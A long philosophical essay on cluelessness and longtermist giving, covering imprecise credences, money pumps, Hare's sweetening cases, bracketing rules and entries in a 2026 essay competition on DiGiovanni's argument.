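Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, draws a more hopeful lesson from history. He imagines someone in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. They could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but might have guessed that peace, careful reflection, good institutions and wisdom would be valuable. Tomasik suggests that these may still be among the best things to promote, because they worked for people who were unaware of most of what was coming.

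DiGiovanni agrees that this is evidence, but considers it weak. Peace and reflection helped over the past two centuries because human societies and needs stayed similar enough for the same things to remain useful. Peace and reflection might affect superintelligent AI or the settlement of space through quite different mechanisms. A small piece of evidence also can't make one of two incomparable options better than the other, just as adding a small guaranteed bonus to a project with a wide range of expected values doesn't make it better than doing nothing.

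The altruist of 1800 may not even have succeeded. Better institutions and more knowledge made people richer and healthier, but they also helped produce factory farms and nuclear weapons. If AI causes a catastrophe this century, faster progress after 1800 may have been a mistake. Tomasik's example gives a good reason to prefer peace and reflection for the next few generations, when societies may still resemble ours, but a much weaker reason for the far future.

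### Unawareness as ordinary uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill accept that longtermists are missing important considerations, but they don't think this requires a new way of making decisions. They compare failing to picture a possibility in detail to lacking any other kind of information. A doctor might choose a different treatment after seeing a test result, but can still make a rational choice before it arrives. When a list of possibilities is incomplete, they recommend adding a catch-all for the rest. They also point out that better options nobody has thought of don't make the known ones worse.

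The last point is correct but doesn't address backfire. The rest of the reply depends on whether people can give the catch-all a reasonable value.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, try to show that they can. They discuss solar geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Its side effects are mostly unknown, and trying it on a large scale would probably reveal some that nobody has imagined. They think someone could expect such surprises and still reasonably judge, at least roughly, that geoengineering has positive expected value. They compare this to choosing between a film festival and an evening at home. People make this choice without difficulty, even though part of a festival's appeal is the chance of discovering a kind of film they have never heard of.

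Their model also leaves room for caution. Suppose geoengineering has an 80% chance of leading to outcomes we have thought of, worth +10 on average, and a 20% chance of leading to something else, worth v. Its expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × v = 8 + 0.2v,

which is positive if v is above −40. A person who thinks the surprises would be worse than that should reject geoengineering, even though it looks good on everything they know.

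The calculation uses v but doesn't show how to estimate it. A festival-goer can estimate it from earlier festivals. For geoengineering, large volcanic eruptions provide a partial guide, because they also put reflective particles into the stratosphere. But longtermists also need to know how geoengineering would affect wars, the spread of technology and the chance of a lock-in over thousands of years. Roussos and Buhler object that Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how to value the catch-all in such cases.

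Buhler calls this situation "determinative unawareness", in which whether an action is desirable depends crucially on possibilities the agent hasn't conceived of or can't. In Buhler's example, a donor named Lola is considering giving to a campaign for geoengineering. If she cared only about the next century's climate, she might know enough to decide. As a longtermist, she also cares about effects on extinction and lock-in, most of which she can't picture. Buhler thinks hardly any past decisions are similar enough to help her estimate the value of these unknown effects.

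Buhler also gives an example of evidence that would help. Suppose scientists discovered that civilisations likely to do more harm than good usually die out before they develop industry. Humanity's survival past that stage would then be a reason to expect it to do good, even if we couldn't imagine most of what it will do. Nobody has found such evidence. Buhler doesn't claim to have proved that it is unavailable, but puts the burden of proof on longtermists.

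The objection is right about a real gap, because adding a catch-all to a model doesn't help until someone gives it a value. It is less clear that every reasonable range of values must be wide enough to prevent a decision. Greaves and MacAskill believe their estimates remain reasonable once they allow for unawareness. Buhler disagrees, but neither side has a method for deciding how wide the range should be.

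### Saving and research

The empirical premise covers every pair of actions, so a single exception would refute it. Saving and research are obvious candidates, since they seem to leave difficult choices to people who know more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a government could create a fund that pays out only when a sufficiently good way to help the far future is found. Long-term funds have precedents. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on the condition that most of the money stay invested for a century and the rest for two. By 1990, Boston's share had grown to nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

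DiGiovanni replies that even a private decision to save could do harm. The money might have paid for an urgent project that would have done enormous good, and other people might follow the saver's example. Research could also lead someone to later choose a worse project than they would have chosen without it.

These harms are possible, but DiGiovanni himself says that possibility isn't enough. He would need grounds for thinking the harms could be about as weighty as the benefit of knowing more. He points to how little anyone knows about the effects on lock-in, which is a reason for doubt. But his argument is less convincing here than for missile defence or a public warning, where people have good reason to expect a harmful reaction.

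### Where the line falls

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in the 2026 competition, looks for exceptions by starting with imaginary choices and gradually making them more realistic. The first choice is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, assuming that extinction would be bad. Almost everyone would agree that it is better not to press the button. One reader objected that this case is too easy because it specifies the consequences in advance.

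The next choice is whether to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. The AI might fail, and people who survived the attack might become more careful, so stopping it could conceivably make extinction more likely in the long run. The story compares this to putting out small forest fires, which can make later ones worse. The effect hardly matters if the AI would almost certainly succeed, but it matters more the weaker the AI is.

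An example with invented numbers shows when it becomes decisive. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from later dangers, and surviving an attack would reduce this to 10%. If the attack has a probability s of killing everyone, allowing it leads to a total extinction risk of

s + (1 − s) × 10%,

and stopping it leaves the risk at 20%. Stopping the attack therefore lowers the risk of extinction if s is above about 11%. An AI with a 90% chance of success is far above that line, but a nuclear attack with a 1% chance of killing everyone is below it. The people who would die in such an attack are of course reason enough to prevent it.

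Now suppose nobody knows how much survivors would learn, and any estimate of the resulting reduction in later risk, from zero to ten percentage points, seems reasonable. Stopping the AI still lowers the risk of extinction on every estimate, while stopping the nuclear attack lowers it on some and raises it on others. So a choice can have a clear answer despite a good deal of unawareness, as long as the direct effect is larger than any reasonable estimate of the indirect ones.

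Real choices are much less clear. Later in the story, someone attempts to make the US government take nuclear risks more seriously. The direct effect is tiny, and the attempt might also distract officials from AI, or make them more afraid of Russia and more ready to retaliate. One of the passengers is sure the line falls before this case, but can't say exactly where.

DiGiovanni accepts that a good argument about two particular actions could defeat his claim, though he thinks the burden of proof is high. This position is more modest than the empirical premise suggests, because it allows for exceptions that nobody has yet found. An exception would help a longtermist donor only if the donor could fund the action and its direct effect was large enough to outweigh any reasonable estimate of its side effects.

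## Whether a best guess can still rank interventions

A longtermist donor could act on a best guess, as most people do when they can't fully analyse a choice. The donor would settle on one probability that a project helps and one estimate of how much good or harm it might do. DiGiovanni objects that any such numbers would be arbitrary for the far future. His critics give several arguments for choosing them anyway.

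### Having to choose

Nate Soares of MIRI points out that people have to act whether or not they feel able to estimate. Someone forced at gunpoint to bet on an exact minute should make their best guess, however uncomfortable that feels. Waiting for more information is also a choice. Some critics conclude that any two actions can be compared.

DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to prefer one option. Experiments also suggest that forced choices are a poor guide to what people prefer. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to rank gambles, and about 40% said at least once that they couldn't. People chose less consistently when they were forced to choose. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, also observed choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't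 explain.

These results don't show that people are right to leave options unranked. Nielsen and Rigotti also think the gaps in people's rankings came more from their tastes than from their beliefs about probabilities, whereas DiGiovanni's problem is mainly about beliefs.

### Judgement that is slightly better than chance

The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argues that considered judgements only have to be slightly better than chance. Forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and he thinks similar reasoning should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do good.

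DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that such intuitions track total consequences. The forecasting record is slight evidence that they do, but people may also systematically overlook certain kinds of consideration. Suppose a judgement has a 55% chance of being right based on the forecasting record alone, and a 45% chance based on the evidence of bias alone. The combined figure is above 50% only if the forecasting record deserves more than half the weight. Lewis could set the weight by intuition, but the two sides disagree about how reliable such intuitions are.

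Lewis's argument works better for the early steps of a plan, such as whether a treaty will pass, than for the treaty's effect on the next ten thousand years.

### Elga's case for precise credences

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences, on the grounds that there is no acceptable rule for how people with imprecise credences should act. He admits that this conclusion sounds odd. For example, if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems strange to be exactly 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste.

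His test is a pair of weather bets that guarantees $5 to anyone who takes both. If p is the probability of rain, the expected value in dollars is 15 − 25p for the bet on dry weather and 25p − 10 for the bet on rain. The dry bet is worth taking if p is below 60%, and the rain bet if p is above 40%, so everyone with a precise credence has reason to take at least one. Under the maximality rule, someone whose credence runs from 10% to 80% may decline both.

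Elga considers several repairs. People could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then have to be worth exactly $45 to them, which is as arbitrary as an exact credence. People could instead narrow their range to fit whatever they have just done, but then putting on a raincoat would make them more confident of rain.

People could also decline the first bet and plan to take the second. Elga objects that the second bet offers the same money at the same odds whether or not the first was ever offered, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. He thinks a rule against breaking plans makes no more sense for such a person than a rule against breaking mirrors. This is the weakest step in his argument. Critics think he assumes too much about how rational people make a series of choices, since someone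 who remembers declining the first bet can see that declining the second would give up a certain gain.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off than when they started, although each trade seemed acceptable. A simple one has three steps:

1. A donor controls a $1,000 grant for AI safety and can't rank it against a $1,000 grant for arms control.
2. Someone offers to swap it for the arms control grant, and the donor agrees.
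3. The same person offers a $990 grant for AI safety in return. The donor can't rank these two either, and agrees again.

The donor has lost $10, but could have avoided this by refusing the last swap. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore describes a series of choices in which a rational donor has to lose, even though the donor can stop at any point and take the grant on offer.

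| Choice | Stop and take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990 for AI safety | Continue |
| 2 | $980 for AI safety | Continue |
| 3 | $1,000 for arms control | Continue |
| 4 | $1,000 for AI safety | Take $990 for arms control |

Gustafsson reasons backwards from choice 4, where the donor might take either grant. Continuing at choice 3 could therefore lead to $990 for arms control, which is worse than the $1,000 for arms control available by stopping, and couldn't lead to anything the donor prefers to that $1,000. A cautious donor would stop there. At choice 2 the donor can't rank $980 for AI safety against the $1,000 for arms control that would follow, and might take either. Continuing at choice 1 could therefore lead to $980 for AI safety instead of $990, and couldn't lead to anything the donor prefers to the $990. So the donor stops at choice 1 with $990, although continuing to the end would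 have made the full $1,000 available.

This argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available, not on those already turned down. Without that assumption, donors can refuse any option worse than one they have passed up. They would never take $990 for arms control after declining $1,000 for it, so they could safely continue and collect the full AI safety grant.

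*There are no coherence theorems* points out that money pumps prove nothing without substantive assumptions, and argues that a crucial one is likely false. Gustafsson himself accepts, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025), that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against circular preferences. DiGiovanni adds that a money pump can't show which project has better consequences. At most, it shows that the donor should have some complete ranking.

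### Hare's boxes

In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare considers a person who can't rank two prizes, such as an alpine holiday and a beach holiday. Adding a dollar to either holiday doesn't make the person prefer it to the other, although they prefer each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without one. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening.

Now a coin toss decides which ticket goes into which of two closed boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar.

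| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Alpine | Beach |
| Right box | Beach + $1 | Alpine + $1 |

Both boxes offer the same chances of each holiday, so it seems obvious that the person should take the box with the dollar. But they also know that, however the coin landed, they wouldn't prefer that box's contents if they could see inside both. If lacking a preference between the contents justified lacking one between the boxes, nobody would have to take the box with the dollar. Some philosophers avoid the conflict by denying that rational people can have incomplete preferences.

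Francis and Gustafsson show that people shouldn't always defer to what they would think with full information. Someone deciding whether to bet on a coin toss knows that, with full information, they would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can still be right for them not to bet.

The maximality rule recommends the right-hand box, because that box is worth exactly one dollar more in expectation however someone values the two holidays. The boxes are therefore not a counterexample to the rule.

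In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell uses Hare's case to argue against DiGiovanni that one option can be better in prospect even when we know that a better-informed person wouldn't prefer its result. But DiGiovanni's idealised self reasons better than we do from the same evidence. It hasn't looked inside the boxes either, so it would also take the dollar.

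### Two people and one coin

A newer version of Hare's puzzle involves more than one person. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and that a coin toss decides the careers of two people, here called Ann and Ben.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lottery | Ann artist, Ben banker | Ann banker, Ben artist |
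| Matched lottery | Both artists, Ann slightly better paid | Both bankers |

In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of each career. The matched lottery gives Ann a slightly better life as an artist and is just as good for Ben, so it seems better overall. But neither of its results is better than either result of the mixed lottery, because every comparison involves one person moving between incomparable careers, and it is hard to see how one lottery could be better than another without having a better possible result.

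Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability. They also say that its defenders should give up the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its results is better than some result of the other. Dropping this principle makes sense for someone who represents incomparability by a set of complete rankings. Two artists are better than one of each on rankings that put being an artist first, and two bankers are better on rankings that put being a banker first. Every ranking therefore places one result of the matched lottery (two artists or two bankers) above the mixed lottery's one of each, but the rankings disagree about which one.

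Francis and Gustafsson give another reason to drop the principle. Suppose you can choose between a job with a $160,000 salary and 35 days of holiday, and an even chance of getting either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so you can reasonably prefer the certain offer even if you can't rank it against either possible result of the gamble. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) explores the alternative of keeping the principle and rejecting independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which is better.

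Tarsney and colleagues' argument is therefore a bigger problem for people who defer to their better-informed selves than for DiGiovanni, who can accept that the matched lottery is better.

### Why a little evidence doesn't break the tie

If good and bad effects seem about equally likely, a donor may want to let any small piece of evidence decide. DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose its signatures rise from 34,000 to 40,000, and someone takes this as slight evidence that a pause would reduce risk. If their earlier evidence was exactly balanced, they should now favour the pause.

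But suppose they thought a pause might change the risk of catastrophe by anything from a fall of three percentage points to a rise of two, and the signatures shift that range by a hundredth of a point in the pause's favor. The range now runs from a fall of 3.01 to a rise of 1.99, so the maximality rule still permits either choice. The dollar settles the choice in Hare's case because the boxes are otherwise identical in expectation. A pause and no pause differ in many other ways, and a small piece of evidence doesn't reduce the uncertainty about those differences.

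One entrant in the 2026 essay competition has a different explanation for why the signatures seem not to matter. A person who is unmoved by them may have a precise but unstable credence, which a few more minutes' thought would change more than 6,000 signatures do. This is plausible, so insensitivity to weak evidence doesn't prove that credences are imprecise. But it does show that someone who already has imprecise credences can't escape the problem by looking for a tie-breaker.

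### Whether the argument proves too much

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions have the same features as longtermist ones. Someone choosing a job can't model the consequences precisely and hasn't thought of every possibility, yet we don't call them clueless. DiGiovanni answers, as with the sandwich, that longtermist decisions have these features to a greater degree.

The competition entrant replies that nobody can know how much they have overlooked about sandwiches either, because the overlooked dangers are by definition missing from their model. But a record of results also counts dangers that nobody has thought of. If sandwiches had a one in 1,000 chance of killing the eater, from any cause, the chance of surviving 5,000 of them would be

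0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

That record only covers the eater's safety. DiGiovanni accepts that someone who asked whether the sandwich was best for the whole future of the universe would be as clueless as they are about an AI law. His argument doesn't affect everyday choices, because people usually make them for more immediate reasons.

Geopolitical forecasting is a harder case for him. Next year's politics are always new in some respects, yet good forecasters still give precise probabilities that turn out to be useful. If the far future is only a more extreme version of the same problem, he has to say roughly where such estimates stop being informative. He can't give an exact point, but there may still be a difference between forecasting next year and forecasting the next million years.

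Richard Chappell compares the argument to radical skepticism, such as doubt that the external world exists. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad in prospect than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. A commenter asked him to imagine an "Anti-Richard" who is equally sure that such a war would be good, because survivors might become more careful or aliens with better values might replace us. We have an evolutionary reason to trust our fear of heights, since people who thought it safe to jump off cliffs died, but no similar process has tested anyone's judgement about the total effects of nuclear war.

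Chappell answers that every philosophical belief, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future, eventually depends on judgements that somebody could dispute. This is a fair defence of keeping a belief one can't prove to a skeptic, but it doesn't help an undecided donor choose between the two Richards. For that, Chappell offers the principle that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. His critic regards the principle as one more consideration to weigh against the others.

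### Simulated agents

Some defenders of precise credences say these lead to better decisions in practice. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tests this with simulations that the AI model Claude Fable 5 designed and wrote up for the competition.

In one simulation, agents chose 500 times in a row among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. They got noisy feedback about each project they tried. Over 300 runs, an agent with precise credences earned an average of about 661 units. An agent with imprecise credences that picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out earned about 670, which was not a meaningful difference. Another imprecise agent took the safe option unless a project looked good on every estimate. It earned zero because it never tried a project and so never got the feedback it needed to learn which ones were good.

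These results count against the practical case for precision, since the imprecise agent did just as well if it was willing to experiment. In another simulation, where agents made a single choice with balanced evidence and no feedback, a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss. dan.pandori concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such choices, but argues that real altruists choose policies over time and learn by acting.

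A third model compares staying with familiar work, worth one unit per period, with trying something new. If the new work succeeds, it earns two units per period. If it fails, it does 50 units of harm once and the agent goes back to the familiar work. Over T periods, trying it gains T units if it succeeds and loses 51 if it fails, including the period spent finding out. It breaks even when the probability of success is

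51 ÷ (T + 51).

That is 34% for 100 periods and 9% for 500. An agent who thinks the probability could be anywhere from 15% to 90% should therefore try the new work if 500 periods are left, because trying it is better on every estimate in that range.

DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also distinguished between discovering some new considerations and discovering all the ones that determine whether an action does good. Discovering them all could take far longer, and nobody knows how much time there is. If the number of periods, T, could reasonably be anything from 100 to 500, the agent with a 15% to 90% range can't reach a verdict, because at 100 periods the probability of success has to exceed 34%, which falls within that range.

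The model also assumes that failure is survivable. If a failed experiment did 1,000 units of harm, the break-even probability at 500 periods would rise to 67%. If it caused extinction or a bad lock-in, there would be no later periods in which to apply the lesson. The simulations are a good argument for experimenting with projects that give feedback and can't do lasting damage, but a much weaker one for the interventions longtermists care about most.

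### Backfire as a cost to estimate

If best guesses are legitimate, a backfire pathway is a cost like any other. Suppose a public warning about a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of prompting precautions worth 10 units and a 5% chance of helping an attacker do 40 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.30 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = +1,

so a donor should fund it unless the money could do more elsewhere. Finding another pathway would lower the total without making it impossible to calculate.

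The estimate can also help improve the project. If leaving out technical details cut the chance of precautions to 27% and the chance of helping an attacker to 2%, the warning would be worth 2.7 − 0.8 = +1.9. The estimate also shows how much research is worth. Suppose the original 5% chance of helping an attacker is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 2% and 8%. The original warning is then worth either +2.2 or −0.2. Someone who learned which was true before deciding would issue the warning only in the better case. This would raise the average value from 1 to 1.1, so they should give up at most 0.1 units to find out.

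But a best guess doesn't make the warning robustly good. Elga argues that each person should have a precise credence, though he says his argument allows different people to have different credences on the same evidence. A donor who puts the chance of helping an attacker at 5% would pay for the warning, while an equally reasonable donor who puts it at 8% would pay to stop it.

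## Whether a remaining asymmetry can guide choice

A donor can accept that the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities and still look for something that favours one action over another. An essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, held in August 2026, drew 76 entries. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a researcher who has written about cluelessness with DiGiovanni. All three had argued for some form of cluelessness before, so they were hard to persuade. They gave $2,500 to the philosopher Elliott Thornley and $1,500 each to the writer Magnus Vinding and a pseudonymous author, but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. The organisers reported that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds.

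The winning essays all accept imprecise credences. Thornley and Vinding object to the maximality rule or to what follows from it, while the pseudonymous author defends an older proposal called bracketing.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can weigh

Most people would fund bednets rather than wishes because nets save children's lives, and they don't think their ignorance of the distant future should stop them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a decision rule called bracketing, which means basing a decision on the consequences one is not clueless about and setting the others aside.

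Their example has three beneficiaries: a child at risk of malaria, a sick child who could receive a wish, and future people. Future people do badly if the world's resources run out and well if they don't.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people, resources run out | Future people, resources last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Fund a wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

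If the donor funds the wish, resources have a 30% chance of running out. Future people then get 0.3 × −100 + 0.7 × 50 = 5 on average, and the total is 6. Funding nets might make the shortage more or less likely, because saving lives affects both population and technology. Suppose any probability from 20% to 80% is reasonable. Future people then get between 20 and −70 on average, so the total for nets runs from 30 down to −60. Because the wish's total of 6 falls within that range, the maximality rule can't rank the two options.

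Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, so their example doesn't work as intended. With that range, nets could never be better for future people than the wish, so their interests would count clearly against nets, and no form of bracketing would favour nets. Starting the range at 20% fixes the example.

The rule has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor looks at each beneficiary separately. Nets are clearly better for the child at risk of malaria, and the wish is clearly better for the sick child, but it's unclear which is better for future people. The donor therefore leaves future people out and adds up the rest, which gives 10 for nets and 1 for the wish.

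Under top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare gives a clear answer. The two children form such a group, because nets provide 10 units and the wish provides 1. Adding future people would make the answer unclear, so the donor stops there and funds nets. If there are several such groups, an option wins only if it is better for at least one of them and worse for none.

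### Where the two versions disagree

The order of these steps can change the result. In the next example, three people's welfare depends on whether a claim is true, and it is reasonable to give that claim any probability from 0% to 100%.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, claim true | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, claim false | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, claim true | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
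| Option B, claim false | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is clearly better off with A. Person 2 is better off with A only if the claim is more than two thirds likely to be true, and Person 3 only if it is less than one third likely. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets Persons 2 and 3 aside and chooses A, even though B gives a higher total whether or not the claim is true. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better overall if it has a better result in every possible state of the world. Top-down bracketing includes all three people, because their combined welfare gives a clear answer, and chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

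Both versions can rank options in a circle. Suppose there are three options and two people, and again nobody knows how likely the claim is.

| | Person 1 | Person 2, claim true | Person 2, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Option B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Option C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It's unclear whether A or B is better for Person 2, so the comparison depends only on Person 1, and A beats B because it is better for Person 1. B beats C for the same reason. But C is better than A for Person 2 by at least 8 units, which outweighs Person 1's loss of 2, so C beats A. This cycle arises because Person 2 counts only in the comparison between A and C.

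Someone with circular rankings may be open to a money pump. Kollin and colleagues reply that people should first rule out any plan that includes choosing an option with a lower total on every reasonable estimate, and use bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. In the standard money pump, someone who starts with A can swap it for a slightly worse version of A, and can later swap A for B or C. Under the revised rule, this person ends up with B and never takes the worse version of A. This blocks the pump, but the revised rule sometimes departs from the original ranking, since bracketing alone ranks the worse version of A above B. Kollin and colleagues also suspect that the revised rule handles research badly, because new information can change whose interests a donor should set aside.

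### Which causes bracketing favours

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term causes, because we are usually more clueless about the distant future than about the next few years. Longtermists might reply that we know extinction would be bad and a flourishing civilisation good. They answer that we could know this without knowing whether an action makes extinction more or less likely. Bracketing therefore most clearly favours health charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation.

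However, an effect can be close in time and still be unclear. A campaign against meat-eating would spare farmed animals, but farms also take up land where wild animals would otherwise live. If wild animals have bad lives on average, fewer farms could mean more suffering. In an example from Clifton, the campaign is good for farmed animals as a group and bad for wild animals as a group, and nobody can weigh the two effects together. Top-down bracketing then gives no answer. It might also give none on pausing AI development, which could protect people alive today or endanger them by putting a careless developer in the lead.

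The answer also depends on who or what counts as a beneficiary. Almost any action changes which people are born later. One group could be the happy people who would exist only if a donor funded nets, and another could be those who would exist only if the donor funded wishes. These groups favour different options, so top-down bracketing can't choose between nets and wishes after all. Clifton thinks the rule is more likely to give answers if the beneficiaries are regions of space and time. That makes the rule more useful but harder to justify, because nobody cares about a region of space for its own sake.

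### A defence based on individual people

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous prizewinner Impartial Partially (2026), argues that it was a mistake to reject the bottom-up version. If altruists care about individuals, they should ask what is better for each person before adding anything up. In the three-person example, Person 1 is certain to lose if we choose B, and so can complain about that choice. Given what we know, neither of the others can say that A is worse for them. So one person gives us a reason to choose A, and nobody gives us a reason to choose B.

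*Impartial Partially* supports this with an imaginary world of infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level. Someone who looked only at the overall distribution would see no change, although every person is much better off.

The example shows that facts about individuals can matter, but it involves no uncertainty. As Mogensen pointed out as a judge, the case for bottom-up bracketing depends on how we identify people when we are uncertain. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would receive 20 units under B. Choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would receive nothing, so Twiggy has a much bigger complaint about A than Person 1 has about B. A defender of bottom-up bracketing would have to explain why "Person 2" is a better description than "Twiggy" for moral purposes.

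Clifton worried more about people who may never exist. Suppose Alice would have a happy life if we chose A and would not exist if we chose B. If not existing counts as zero welfare, Alice is better off with A, and so she counts. There may be billions of people like her under each option, and nobody knows which group would gain more. Impartial Partially questions whether people who never exist have any level of welfare, but accepts that a future person's misery would be a reason not to create them. The essay's view is that a good theory should give no verdict when real reasons of this kind conflict and nobody can weigh them.

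That is a reasonable position, but it makes bottom-up bracketing less useful to a donor. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, but he doubted that either version would guide many real choices. Donating nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we can't set all of them aside.

A commenter gave an example in which bracketing seems to go wrong. An action gets you a snack now but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will probably injure someone in a hundred years. It also has large long-term effects that nobody can assess. If those effects might make up for the injury, it is unclear whether the victim is worse off overall. Bracketing then means setting the victim aside and taking the snack. Impartial Partially answered that we usually aren't clueless about whether such an injury is bad for the victim, and that we have other moral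 reasons not to injure people. Buhler pointed out that, by the same standard, you may not know whether the snack improves your own life overall, in which case bracketing would give no guidance about taking it.

### Mixing two bets with a coin

Thornley accepts imprecise credences and uses them to argue against DiGiovanni's conclusion. Suppose any probability from 1% to 99% is reasonable for some claim. You can take a bet that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, a bet that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an option that saves 40 lives for certain. You could also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets.

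| Probability that the claim is true | Bet on true | Bet on false | Coin toss | Certain option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 50 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 50 | 40 |

If p is the probability that the claim is true, the coin toss saves an average of

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

lives, whatever p is. Neither bet beats the certain option on every estimate, but the coin toss does. Even under the maximality rule, then, you should prefer the toss to saving 40 lives for certain. If this is right, it refutes the claim that nobody is ever justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, provided that real choices sometimes have this structure.

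The certain option loses because it is never the best of the three. At every probability, at least one of the bets saves 50 or more lives in expectation. An option that saved 60 lives for certain would not lose this way, because it would be the best of the three whenever the probability was between 40% and 60%. Thornley uses a result from decision theory. Under standard assumptions, if an action is not the best under any probability function in the set, some random mixture of the other actions beats it under all of them.

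Thornley proposes that choosing an action is wrong if it isn't best on any reasonable probability function, and permissible if it is uniquely best on at least one. In practice, you could write down the probabilities you would give if forced to, and do whatever has the highest expected value on those numbers. This is close to the liberal rule and again results in acting on a best guess, although he doesn't claim that the best guess is more accurate than the alternatives.

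The rule would allow a donor to fund AI safety research if it was best on the donor's forced guess. It would also allow another donor to fund a rival project, or even a campaign against the research, if that was best on a different reasonable estimate. It mainly rules out compromises that are not best on any reasonable estimate.

The case for the coin toss also assumes that the bets have no downside. If each bet killed 100 people when it was wrong, the toss would save no lives on net, on average, and saving 40 people for certain would be the best option for any probability between 30% and 70%. Longtermist interventions can backfire, so they look more like these bets than like Thornley's. His general result still holds, but fewer cautious options would fail his test.

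### Doubts about the coin toss

Clifton called this a "really neat argument" but gave three reasons to doubt it. An action can be best on one reasonable estimate and terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one estimate, but on another, staying might be very harmful and leaving to campaign for a pause might be best. Clifton doesn't think such thin support should override other moral views. This objection is the most important of the three because it applies to nearly every intervention with a serious backfire pathway.

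His next doubt is that your preference changes after the coin toss. Before the toss, you prefer tossing to saving 40 lives for certain, but you know that whichever way the coin lands, you will no longer prefer the bet it selects to the certain option. Thornley replies that his rule never tells anyone to toss a coin. He uses the toss only to show what is wrong with some of the other options.

Clifton also doubts that we can tell which actions are never best. Thornley offered a simple test for this. For a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish to be best, it would have to be better than donating either $4.99 or $5.01. It's hard to see how thinking about the evidence could show that, so he concluded that a $5 donation is never best.

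One commenter objected that the test seemed to rule out any amount given to any charity. Thornley answered that extreme choices, such as giving away all one's money, could pass. Another commenter found a more basic error, which is that even if $5 is never strictly better than $4.99 and $5.01, it might be exactly as good as both, so all three could be joint best. Thornley agreed that his test doesn't rule actions out. He instead asked whether reflection could ever lead someone to judge the donation at least joint best among everything they could do. He still thinks the answer is no for the $5 donation, but says this is a much harder question.

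The mathematical argument still holds after this concession, but there is no longer an easy way to apply it. A donor can know that some options are mistakes without knowing which ones.

### Preferring one option to some degree

Vinding objects to the maximality rule itself because it lets a single dissenting estimate block a verdict. In his starkest example, a group of people will certainly be tortured for life if no one acts. The expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding one nanosecond of it. Under the maximality rule, acting isn't better than doing nothing. But a tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would turn no preference into a full preference for acting. Vinding thinks preferences should change gradually, as beliefs do.

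He suggests several ways to measure how strongly the evidence favours one option. One of them compares the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value:

degree of preference for A over B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B).

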